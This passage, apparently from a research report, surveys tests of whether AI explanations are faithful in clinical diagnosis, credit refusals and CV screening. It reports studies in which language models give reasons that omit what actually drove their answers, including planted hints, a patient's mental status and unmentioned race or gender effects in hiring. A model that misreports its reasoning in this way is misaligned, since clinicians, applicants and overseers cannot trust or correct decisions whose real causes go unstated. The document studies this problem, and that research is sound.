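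The asthma explanation would do little harm as a guide to treatment, since nobody would try to give a patient asthma. Other features look more like things a doctor could act on. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on the records of 9,847 pneumonia patients. It too linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. The model also predicted lower risk for patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney function. Doctors probably skip this test when a patient looks healthy. Skipping it for a sicker patient would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient.

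A second model predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, and the six factors that raised this estimate most were all drugs, including chemotherapy and a drug for the nausea it causes. The researchers took this as a sign that the patient's cancer might not be responding to treatment. Stopping the drugs would have lowered the predicted risk but left the cancer untreated.

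Caruana and colleagues warn that readable models tempt people to interpret them causally, although the models rest on correlations. A faithful explanation doesn't remove this problem. For the man with a blood pressure of 135, the case for the drug depends on clinical trials in patients like him or, with more assumptions, on a causal graph, and the fact that the model's explanation mentions blood pressure adds little to that case.

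### Comparing what explanations cite with what changes the answer

The asthma rule was a useful warning because it described the model correctly. A language model's self-explanation may leave out what mattered most. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test for this by comparing two quantities for each concept in a question, such as the patient's vital signs:

1. Another language model identifies the concepts and rewrites the question with one concept removed or changed.
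2. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times, with explanations.
3. The concept's causal effect is the amount by which the rewriting shifts the model's answers.
4. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

In symbols, the causal effect of concept *C* in question *x* is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\big\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

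where *Y* is the model's answer, *c′* runs over the *n* altered values, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*ₖₗ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is 0 if the rewriting changes nothing. If there are two possible answers and the share choosing one of them falls from 90% to 60%, it is 0.31.

The faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect and how often explanations cite it. The score is close to 1 if explanations cite concepts roughly in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite the less influential ones. Because each question contains only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues estimated the score with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

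Researchers used 30 medical licensing exam questions about invented patients to test whether three models' explanations cited the concepts that influenced their answers. Each score is a correlation between a concept's influence and how often the explanations cited it, so a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the explanations were right. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The explanations tended to cite influential concepts more often, but the link may have been weak. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which date from 2024 or earlier.

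One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure, is alert and oriented on arrival, insists she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The models had to choose the best long-term treatment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Concept | Causal effect on the answer | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
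| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor checking the recommendation against these explanations would recheck the vital signs and the refusal of treatment. Nothing would prompt them to check whether the patient was really alert, although her alertness affected the answer most. The score for this question was −0.27, but its interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22, which includes zero. The result also depends on how cleanly the rewriting removed the concept, since the sentence that calls the patient alert also calls her anorexic.

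### Deleting the evidence that a model cites

A simpler test is to delete the evidence a model quotes for each reasoning step. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reasoned in up to five steps and quoted the words in the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

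The paper also reports that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and treats this as a likely sign that the stated steps did not drive the answers. But the models had few wrong answers to correct. GPT-5 got 92 of the 100 questions right. The published figures imply that deletions spoiled roughly 5% of its right answers (about five) and corrected about a third of its wrong ones (about three), so its accuracy fell by two points. Claude's fell by one point and Gemini's by five.

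Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. The researchers added a line to each question saying that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74–85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. Clinicians are unlikely to write such a blunt hint, but they may well mention the diagnosis they suspect. If the model agrees and cites only the symptoms, they could mistake their own suspicion for an independent second opinion.

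A physician can tell whether a stated reason makes medical sense, but not whether it led the model to its answer, so medical training doesn't help detect this kind of omission. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three models about equally. The paper describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians were rating the quality of the answers.

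In September 2026, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi ran a larger deletion test with 150 exam questions and six models (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026). Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong, and it was lower for correct answers in all six models. The researchers concluded that correct answers often come with less faithful explanations.

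### What deletion tests can get wrong

Correct answers may instead stay the same when a step is deleted because the evidence for them is stronger. As with the housing refusals, removing one sufficient reason leaves another in place. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes this objection to Afolabi and colleagues' test, which cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that the remaining text makes redundant. The results by difficulty fit this explanation. For MiniMax, one of the models Bolla and colleagues tested, deletions changed 3.5% of answers to easy questions and 38.2% of answers to hard ones.

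Chance can push the figures the other way. A model that gives one answer in 80% of runs and another in 20% will give different answers in 32% of pairs of runs, even if nobody deletes anything. Bolla and colleagues' score does not subtract these chance changes. Models are probably wrong more often when their answers vary between runs, so random variation alone could make the explanations of wrong answers look more faithful. It could also help explain why deletions had less effect when a model gave the same answer more consistently across ten runs.

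Deleting a fact can also leave a case that looks strange, so the model may react to the gap rather than to the missing fact. Sometimes it is unclear what the researchers deleted. In Bolla and colleagues' worked example, a model cited DiGeorge syndrome as one of its reasons for diagnosing DiGeorge syndrome. The test counted this reason as a genuine cause of the diagnosis, although the published summary of the case doesn't mention the syndrome.

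An evaluator can also run both versions repeatedly and delete cited findings together as well as separately. Replacing a finding with a normal value avoids leaving a gap, but the result can be hard to interpret. Matton and colleagues removed concepts from the medical questions rather than replacing them, because it is difficult to judge how much a small change matters, such as a heart's ejection fraction rising from 30 to 35.

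The low percentages from deletion tests therefore don't measure how often the stated reasons were false. Redundancy cannot explain the findings about the unmentioned hints or the patient's mental status, because in both cases the answers changed when researchers changed something the explanations had omitted.

All these tests used exam questions, in which most details serve a purpose and the possible answers are listed at the end. A real patient's record can span many documents, and later entries may overturn earlier ones. A review by Jiang and colleagues cites a finding by Alaa and colleagues that success on exam questions only weakly predicts success on real cases, and that the ranking of models can reverse. The review found no faithfulness test for free-text reasoning over such records. Deletion would probably be even harder to interpret there, because several notes may repeat the same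 finding.

### How explanations affect clinicians' decisions

Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether a model's explanations improve their decisions, because an unfaithful explanation can still help by pointing to something they can check, and a faithful one can make bad advice more persuasive.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing a language model's answer with sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

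Physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when a source seemed to support it. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support the model, and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the model, and in 23 of 25 where none did. These numbers are small, and the study was not randomised. The physicians judged the support themselves, so they may have found a source supportive because they already thought the answer plausible. The sources were also evidence for the answer rather than an account of why the model gave it.

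*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports a randomised experiment on self-explanations. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists worked alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. The table gives the gain in accuracy over radiologists working alone, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

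| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain in accuracy | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% for the top one | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the diagnosis alone, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues attribute its benefit to radiologists being better able to recognise the model's mistakes. The last column supports this explanation for the comparison with the list of five, but not with the diagnosis alone, where radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without the reasoning.

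Some of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right about one more patient in 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to five percentage points of the gain. Results were still better with the reasoning after adjusting for whether GPT-4 was correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

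When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was also right and 94% of the time if the reasoning was wrong. They seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the argument for it.

Results for computed explanations are weaker. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Many studies do not test whether explanations influence decisions. Of 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, none did, and only two showed explanations to clinical users.

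Wrong advice can sway clinicians even without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. To help clinicians override bad advice, an explanation has to counteract this effect.

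### Effects on treatment and patients

Neither Chanda and colleagues nor Spitzer and colleagues measured patient outcomes. Evidence on treatment choice is limited. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patient records without AI, with an AI-recommended dose, and with that dose plus an explanation. The researchers compared these choices with an expert panel's doses, so the study measured agreement with experts, not control of the patients' blood sugar.

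In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a system based on GPT-4o, and followed their patients. The system checked the officers' notes during each visit, flagged problems in yellow or red, and suggested diagnoses and treatments. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the system and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher.

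Independent physicians gave higher ratings to treatment plans from the group with the system. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%, and the reviewers considered the officers' response justified in 28%. Better reasons might have persuaded the officers to follow more of the good advice, but the trial tested the system as a whole and did not vary the explanations.

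*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes another randomised trial, in which a system warned doctors when an AI analysis of a patient's electrocardiogram predicted a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. The trial did not test explanations of the warnings, so it shows that AI output can help patients but not that explanations contribute.

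To isolate the effect of the reasons, a trial would have to give some clinicians the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, a comparison that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends. Such a trial might need to be very large, because adding an explanation is likely to have a smaller effect than the whole system does. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial of more than 9,000 patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, and they report that detecting modest differences in rarer events such as deaths could take over 100,000 patients.

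## Credit refusals and the reasons lenders give

A hospital can choose whether to show clinicians a model's reasons, but US applicants who are refused credit have been entitled to the lender's reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets out what the lender must tell them.

### From a score to a list of reasons

A reason code is a short standard phrase, such as "level of debt", that stands for one factor in a scoring model. To choose the codes for a refused applicant, a lender can compare her points for each factor with a benchmark and list the factors where she fell furthest short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable benchmarks. One is the average points for each factor among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass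 mark, and the other is the average among all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Our borrower scored 12 against a pass mark of 20. The averages in this table are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | −24 (£12,000) | −19 (£9,500) | 5 | −20 (£10,000) | 4 |
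| Income | 30 (£30,000) | 33 (£33,000) | 3 | 42 (£42,000) | 12 |
| Time in job | 6 (2 years) | 6 (2 years) | 0 | 15 (5 years) | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 8 | 37 | 25 |

With the first benchmark, her letter lists debt and then income. Suppose she pays her debt down to £9,500, the average among people who just passed. Her score rises to 30 − 19 + 6 = 17, and the bank refuses her again. Debt was her largest shortfall, but it accounted for only five of the eight points she needed.

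This will happen often with that benchmark. If the people who just passed average exactly the pass mark, the shortfalls add up to the whole gap:

$$\text{pass mark} - \text{score} = \sum_j (b_j - p_j)$$

Here *p*ⱼ is the applicant's points for factor *j* and *b*ⱼ is the benchmark. Matching the benchmark on one factor is enough only if her other factors, taken together, are already as good as the benchmark's. The borrower could still pass by changing only her debt, but she would have to go beyond the benchmark, to £8,000.

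The same application produces a different list under the second benchmark, with income first, time in the job second and debt last. Raising her income to the average of £42,000 would get her the loan, but £38,000 would have been enough. Both lists are acceptable under the commentary, and neither shows how much she would need to change to be approved.

### How the most useful reason can drop off the list

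The bank's formula adds up points, so each factor has its own effect. In a machine-learning model, two factors may matter only in combination, and the lender must decide how to divide their joint effect. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for this. The procedure groups related inputs into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effect of each switch. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons for the refusal.

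In the paper's example, late payments raise an applicant's risk score by 3 and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise it by 4, but neither has any effect alone. When the factors are added one at a time, whichever of these two is added second gets the full 4. Each is second in half of the possible orders, so each averages 2. A letter with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

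The applicant's risk is 9.5 above the reference. Suppose the bank approves anyone who is no more than 6 above it.

| What the applicant brings to the reference level | Risk above reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5 | Refused |
| Late payments (listed first) | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries (listed second) | 7 | Refused |
| Late payments and inquiries | 4 | Approved |
| Utilisation (not listed) | 5.5 | Approved |

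The applicant would be approved if she fixed one problem that the letter leaves out, but not if she fixed only one of the two it lists. If the utilisation figure were a mistake in her credit file, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would treat both factors as having no effect. The housing refusals had the same structure, and the explanation for them had to cover both reasons.

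The reasons a lender gives also depend on the reference profile it compares the applicant with. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the pass mark, because the letter should show applicants where they fell short, and a much stronger profile can draw attention to differences that did not keep them from qualifying.

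### What US law requires in the letter

The rule, reproduced on BankersOnline, requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal specifically. A lender can't write only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. The rule sets no number of reasons, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if it is unclear how that factor relates to repayment.

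The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary accepts "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so our borrower's letter could list "debt" without indicating she has too much of it. Some applicants at first receive only a notice that they may ask for the reasons.

A lender that decides in stages can leave a second obstacle out of its refusal letter. If it refuses an applicant because of her score, the reasons it gives must come from the scoring system. She may raise her score, reapply, and then fail a loan officer's review that she had no warning of. The reasons must cover both stages only when her score falls in a grey area and the officer then refuses her.

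A refused applicant may receive a list of factors that lowered her credit score as well as a list of the lender's reasons. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of inquiries. Under the commentary, this list doesn't replace the reasons for the refusal. The two lists describe different calculations, so an applicant may improve her credit score without addressing the lender's reason for refusing her.

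Regulation B therefore requires true reasons, and a lender can comply fully without giving advice that works. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the requirement is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to show applicants where they fell short so they can improve or correct errors. A truthful list of factors serves the first purpose much better than the second.

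### The withdrawn guidance on AI models

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. The 2022 circular, as ABA Banking Journal summarised it, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample forms if the listed reasons do not accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

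Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and does not criticise either circular. The bureau's main reasons are that it now wants to issue guidance only where this reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), a US advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents and notes that the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change. The legal duty to give accurate reasons therefore still applies when lenders use AI models, but the bureau is less interested in enforcing its own reading of that duty.

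National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the bureau restated the duty in Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026. This may be a mistake for Circular 2022-03, which has a similar number and subject. Shanklin and colleagues, who consulted the regulation in June 2026, mention only the two withdrawn circulars.

Shanklin and colleagues confirm that lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit after the 2026 changes to Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule, effective from July 21, 2026, removed liability for policies that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes.

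### European law

EU law comes closer to requiring a counterfactual. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-203/22) that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this standard. The EU court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

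Under the judgment, this is one acceptable form of explanation, but it isn't compulsory. The explanation also only has to describe the calculation truthfully. A lender might meet that requirement by telling a 25-year-old that she would have passed at 35, although she can't act on that.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly harms their interests. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which again means giving true reasons, not advice. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, borrowers probably can't rely on it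 before then.

### What SHAP measures in a credit score

Lenders often use SHAP to explain models too complex for the simple comparison of points. It splits the model's output into a baseline and one contribution per input:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

The baseline φ₀ is the average output over a comparison group. Each contribution φⱼ is the average change in the output when input *j* is set to the applicant's value, taken over every order in which the inputs could be set. In a model that only adds up weighted inputs, the order makes no difference, and the contribution is the weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. With all applicants as the comparison group, the borrower's contributions are −12 for income, −9 for time in the job and −4 for debt. Adding these to the baseline of 37 gives her score of 12. The contributions equal her shortfalls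 from the commentary's second benchmark, so for a simple scorecard, SHAP and that long-accepted way of choosing reasons are the same calculation.

Researchers often test a language model's explanation by checking whether it agrees with SHAP values. Agreement is evidence that the explanation describes the model, but it does little to show what the borrower should do. Her debt ranks last by SHAP value, yet reducing it to £8,000 was her nearest way to approval by the distance measure used earlier. The SHAP values measure her distance from the average applicant, who is 17 points above the pass mark, and don't account for how easily she can change each input. In one real credit dataset, Cheon and colleagues found that most SHAP lists contained no input that could reverse the refusal by itself.

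An explanation can also match a model's SHAP values and still be bad advice for a borrower. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM, a model that combines many decision trees, on loans from the US platform LendingClub. Its SHAP values showed that a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment, but a borrower would not become more likely to repay by asking for a higher rate.

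A lender's list of reasons can also omit a true cause. In the credit model from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, an earlier default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because another input, the lender's own loan grade, already reflected it. A list of reasons drawn from that ranking would leave out the default, even though it had affected the grade and therefore the decision. The ranking also depends on the algorithm used to produce it. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs for this model, but the input that came first in LIME came eleventh in SHAP. An explanation that agreed with one method could therefore look wrong when checked against the other.

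### Language models that score loans themselves

A lender could skip the scoring model and ask a language model for the probability of repayment. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues tried this with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving them 21 facts about each loan and no training examples. LightGBM predicted repayment better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.61–0.67 for the language models. Averaging LightGBM's predictions with those of Gemma-2-9B, the best language model, lowered the AUROC to 0.70.

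The researchers also asked the models whether each input would help or harm an application, and compared the answers with the models' SHAP values for 250 loans. All three models answered that a higher ratio of debt to income would harm it. The SHAP values matched this answer for two of the models, but for Gemma they showed that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. A borrower who relied on Gemma's answer and reduced a high level of debt could therefore lower her score.

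AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, counted such mismatches in four small open models that predicted company bankruptcies, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. They classed each input's measured effect as positive, negative or neutral from the correlation between its values and its SHAP values. Each model had to choose one of these three labels for the input, either alone or with a short reason. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

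| Model | Loan inputs labelled correctly | Same, with a reason | Average over three tasks | Same, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 50% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 29% | 37% |

Asking for a reason helped slightly on average, but Qwen still did worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the models judged inputs by their names, since words such as "profit" and "liabilities" suggest a direction of effect regardless of how the model uses the numbers. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels in the prompt to reduce this bias.

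The result is weaker evidence about self-explanations than it looks. The question named an input and asked what impact it would have "on the classification task", without giving any other information about the input or mentioning the model's own predictions. A model that correctly described borrowers in general would be marked wrong whenever its own predictions didn't fit that description. The models also predicted poorly, and on licences two of them did worse than chance, so there may have been little consistent behaviour to describe. Neither study tested explanations of individual refusals by changing the stated factor and running the model again, and neither included a frontier model.

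### Language models that describe another model's score

A lender is more likely to keep its scoring model and have a language model write the letter. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, using GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 inputs, ranked the inputs by their contribution to each prediction, and used 500 loans for the test.

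In the first version, the prompt contained the ranking and the language model had to return it. Of 3,000 outputs, 2,999 were valid, and all of those matched the ranking exactly. In the one failure, Claude wrote "Months" instead of "Years" in the name of an input. The models were only copying a list, though, and the output contained no prose in which they could reverse a direction or invent a cause.

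In the second version, the prompt gave the applicant's details, the predicted probability and the loan's actual outcome, but no ranking, and the model had to name the four most important inputs. A chatbot is in a similar position when someone pastes in her application and refusal. The table shows the average share of the four that were correct. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would give 17% on average.

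| Model | Logistic regression | Same, with two examples | XGBoost | Same, with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, no model did much better than random choice, and several results were clearly worse. The reference ranking for logistic regression may partly explain this. It multiplies each weight by the applicant's value without subtracting an average, so an input can rank high even when the applicant's value is ordinary. But the models did little better against the SHAP ranking for XGBoost. Two worked examples helped, but even in the best result only about two of the four reasons were right. A letter listing the models' reasons would probably breach Regulation B, because it would include factors that were not principal reasons and omit some that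 were.

Explanations written in prose can go wrong in more ways. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* audited one explanation by Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow $92,000, and the scoring model put the risk of default at 94%. The prompt listed the four inputs that contributed most to the score and whether each raised or lowered the risk. Loan size came first, with nearly three times the effect of the next input, but Phi-2 never mentioned it. Phi-2 also wrongly attributed the risk to age and income, reversed the effect of the applicant's plan to start a venture, and was right only about home ownership. The applicant could have asked for a smaller loan the same day, but would not have learned from the explanation that loan size mattered.

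The paper proposes three automatic checks on every narrative. Each input it mentions must be among those supplied, each stated direction must match the computed one, and the largest contribution must appear. This explanation failed all three, so the lender could send a standard template instead. The checks cover only the inputs given to the narrator. In this system those were the top four, which made up 72% of the total contributions on average, so the other 28% was not checked.

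One audited failure is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and Phi-2 is far weaker than the models a bank would use in late 2026. Geng and colleagues tested stronger models, but only on lists. Neither study shows how often a current model's letter would give a borrower a wrong direction.

### Asking, narrating or searching

The borrower wants to know what would get her the loan. If a language model had scored her application, the bank could ask the model what she would need to change. The bank would have to run the altered application through the model before passing the suggestion on, because the models that Mayne and colleagues tested were usually wrong about how much an input had to change to alter their decisions.

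A language model that puts a separate system's reasons into words can at best describe her shortfalls to her accurately. The list it receives doesn't include the £8,000 figure.

A direct search of the scoring system would supply that figure and the alternatives, a higher income or more years in the job. She has no access to the system, so the bank has to run the search for her and exclude changes she can't make. None of the three methods shows whether she would become more likely to repay or whether the bank will still use the same model when she returns.

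The search can't replace the legally required reasons. If the bank compares applicants with the overall average, income is the largest of the borrower's three shortfalls and debt the smallest, but a letter containing only the nearest counterfactual would omit income. The bank could list the principal reasons as the law requires, then give the search results separately, with figures and the date they were true. A language model could write both parts, provided software checks every factor, direction and number before the letter goes out.

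## Hiring decisions and the reasons screening models give

A credit scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model that screens CVs can react to anything in the text, including a first name, a hobby or a college. If the model says it rejected a candidate for lacking a skill, the candidate may rewrite the CV or take a course. An employer may drop a criterion or try to remove a bias based on the reasons the model gives for its rejections.

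### Correcting a stated reason when an unstated one matters

Suppose the recruiter who deleted the employment-gap criterion now uses a language model that scores candidates and invites anyone with 60 points or more to an interview. Two candidates have qualifications worth 64 points, and each loses 5 points for an employment gap. The model also takes 6 points off the first candidate because of what her name suggests about her background, but its explanations never mention this. The candidates score 53 and 59. The model rejects both and gives the gap as the reason.

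The recruiter tells the model to ignore gaps. The scores rise to 58 and 64, so only the second candidate gets an interview, even though the stated reason was true for both. If the model then attributes the first candidate's rejection to thin leadership experience, the recruiter may relax that criterion too, but the deduction for the name will remain.

### Race and gender effects missing from the written reasons

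Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for such hidden factors by giving models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name. Every prompt told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added the name, location and culture statement of a real company, Meta, three leading models of the time recommended interviews for Black candidates 6–9 percentage points more often than for white ones. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the difference grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, differences reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

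Asking the three leading models to reason before deciding removed the difference, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a screening tool, find no bias, and later introduce bias by adding a sentence to the prompt.

Keyword searches and a check by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning in any condition with a significant difference. Karvonen and Marks also examined the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Some of those 63 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence of race or gender to mention. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall 10–11 point difference in interview rates.

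Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, repeated the test on seven models with an automated method that also looks for factors nobody has suggested:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions.
2. For each factor, it writes two versions of every application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it.
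3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a justification in the pairs where the decision changed.

If *n*₊ applications succeed only with the factor strengthened and *n*₋ succeed only with it weakened, the effect across *n* applications is

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n}$$

The researchers call a factor an unverbalized bias if this effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the changed pairs. "Bias" here means a consistent influence, whether fair or unfair. The table shows the effects they found in hiring, in percentage points. The ranges cover different ways of signalling the same group, such as changing a name or a pronoun.

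| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

A dash doesn't mean the model was neutral, because the model may have cited the factor too often for it to be counted. Grok's reasoning often mentioned race, doing so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses for one race-related factor, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted a demographic detail and dismissed it as irrelevant. The method is meant to count this as citing the factor, but the detail may still have affected the decision.

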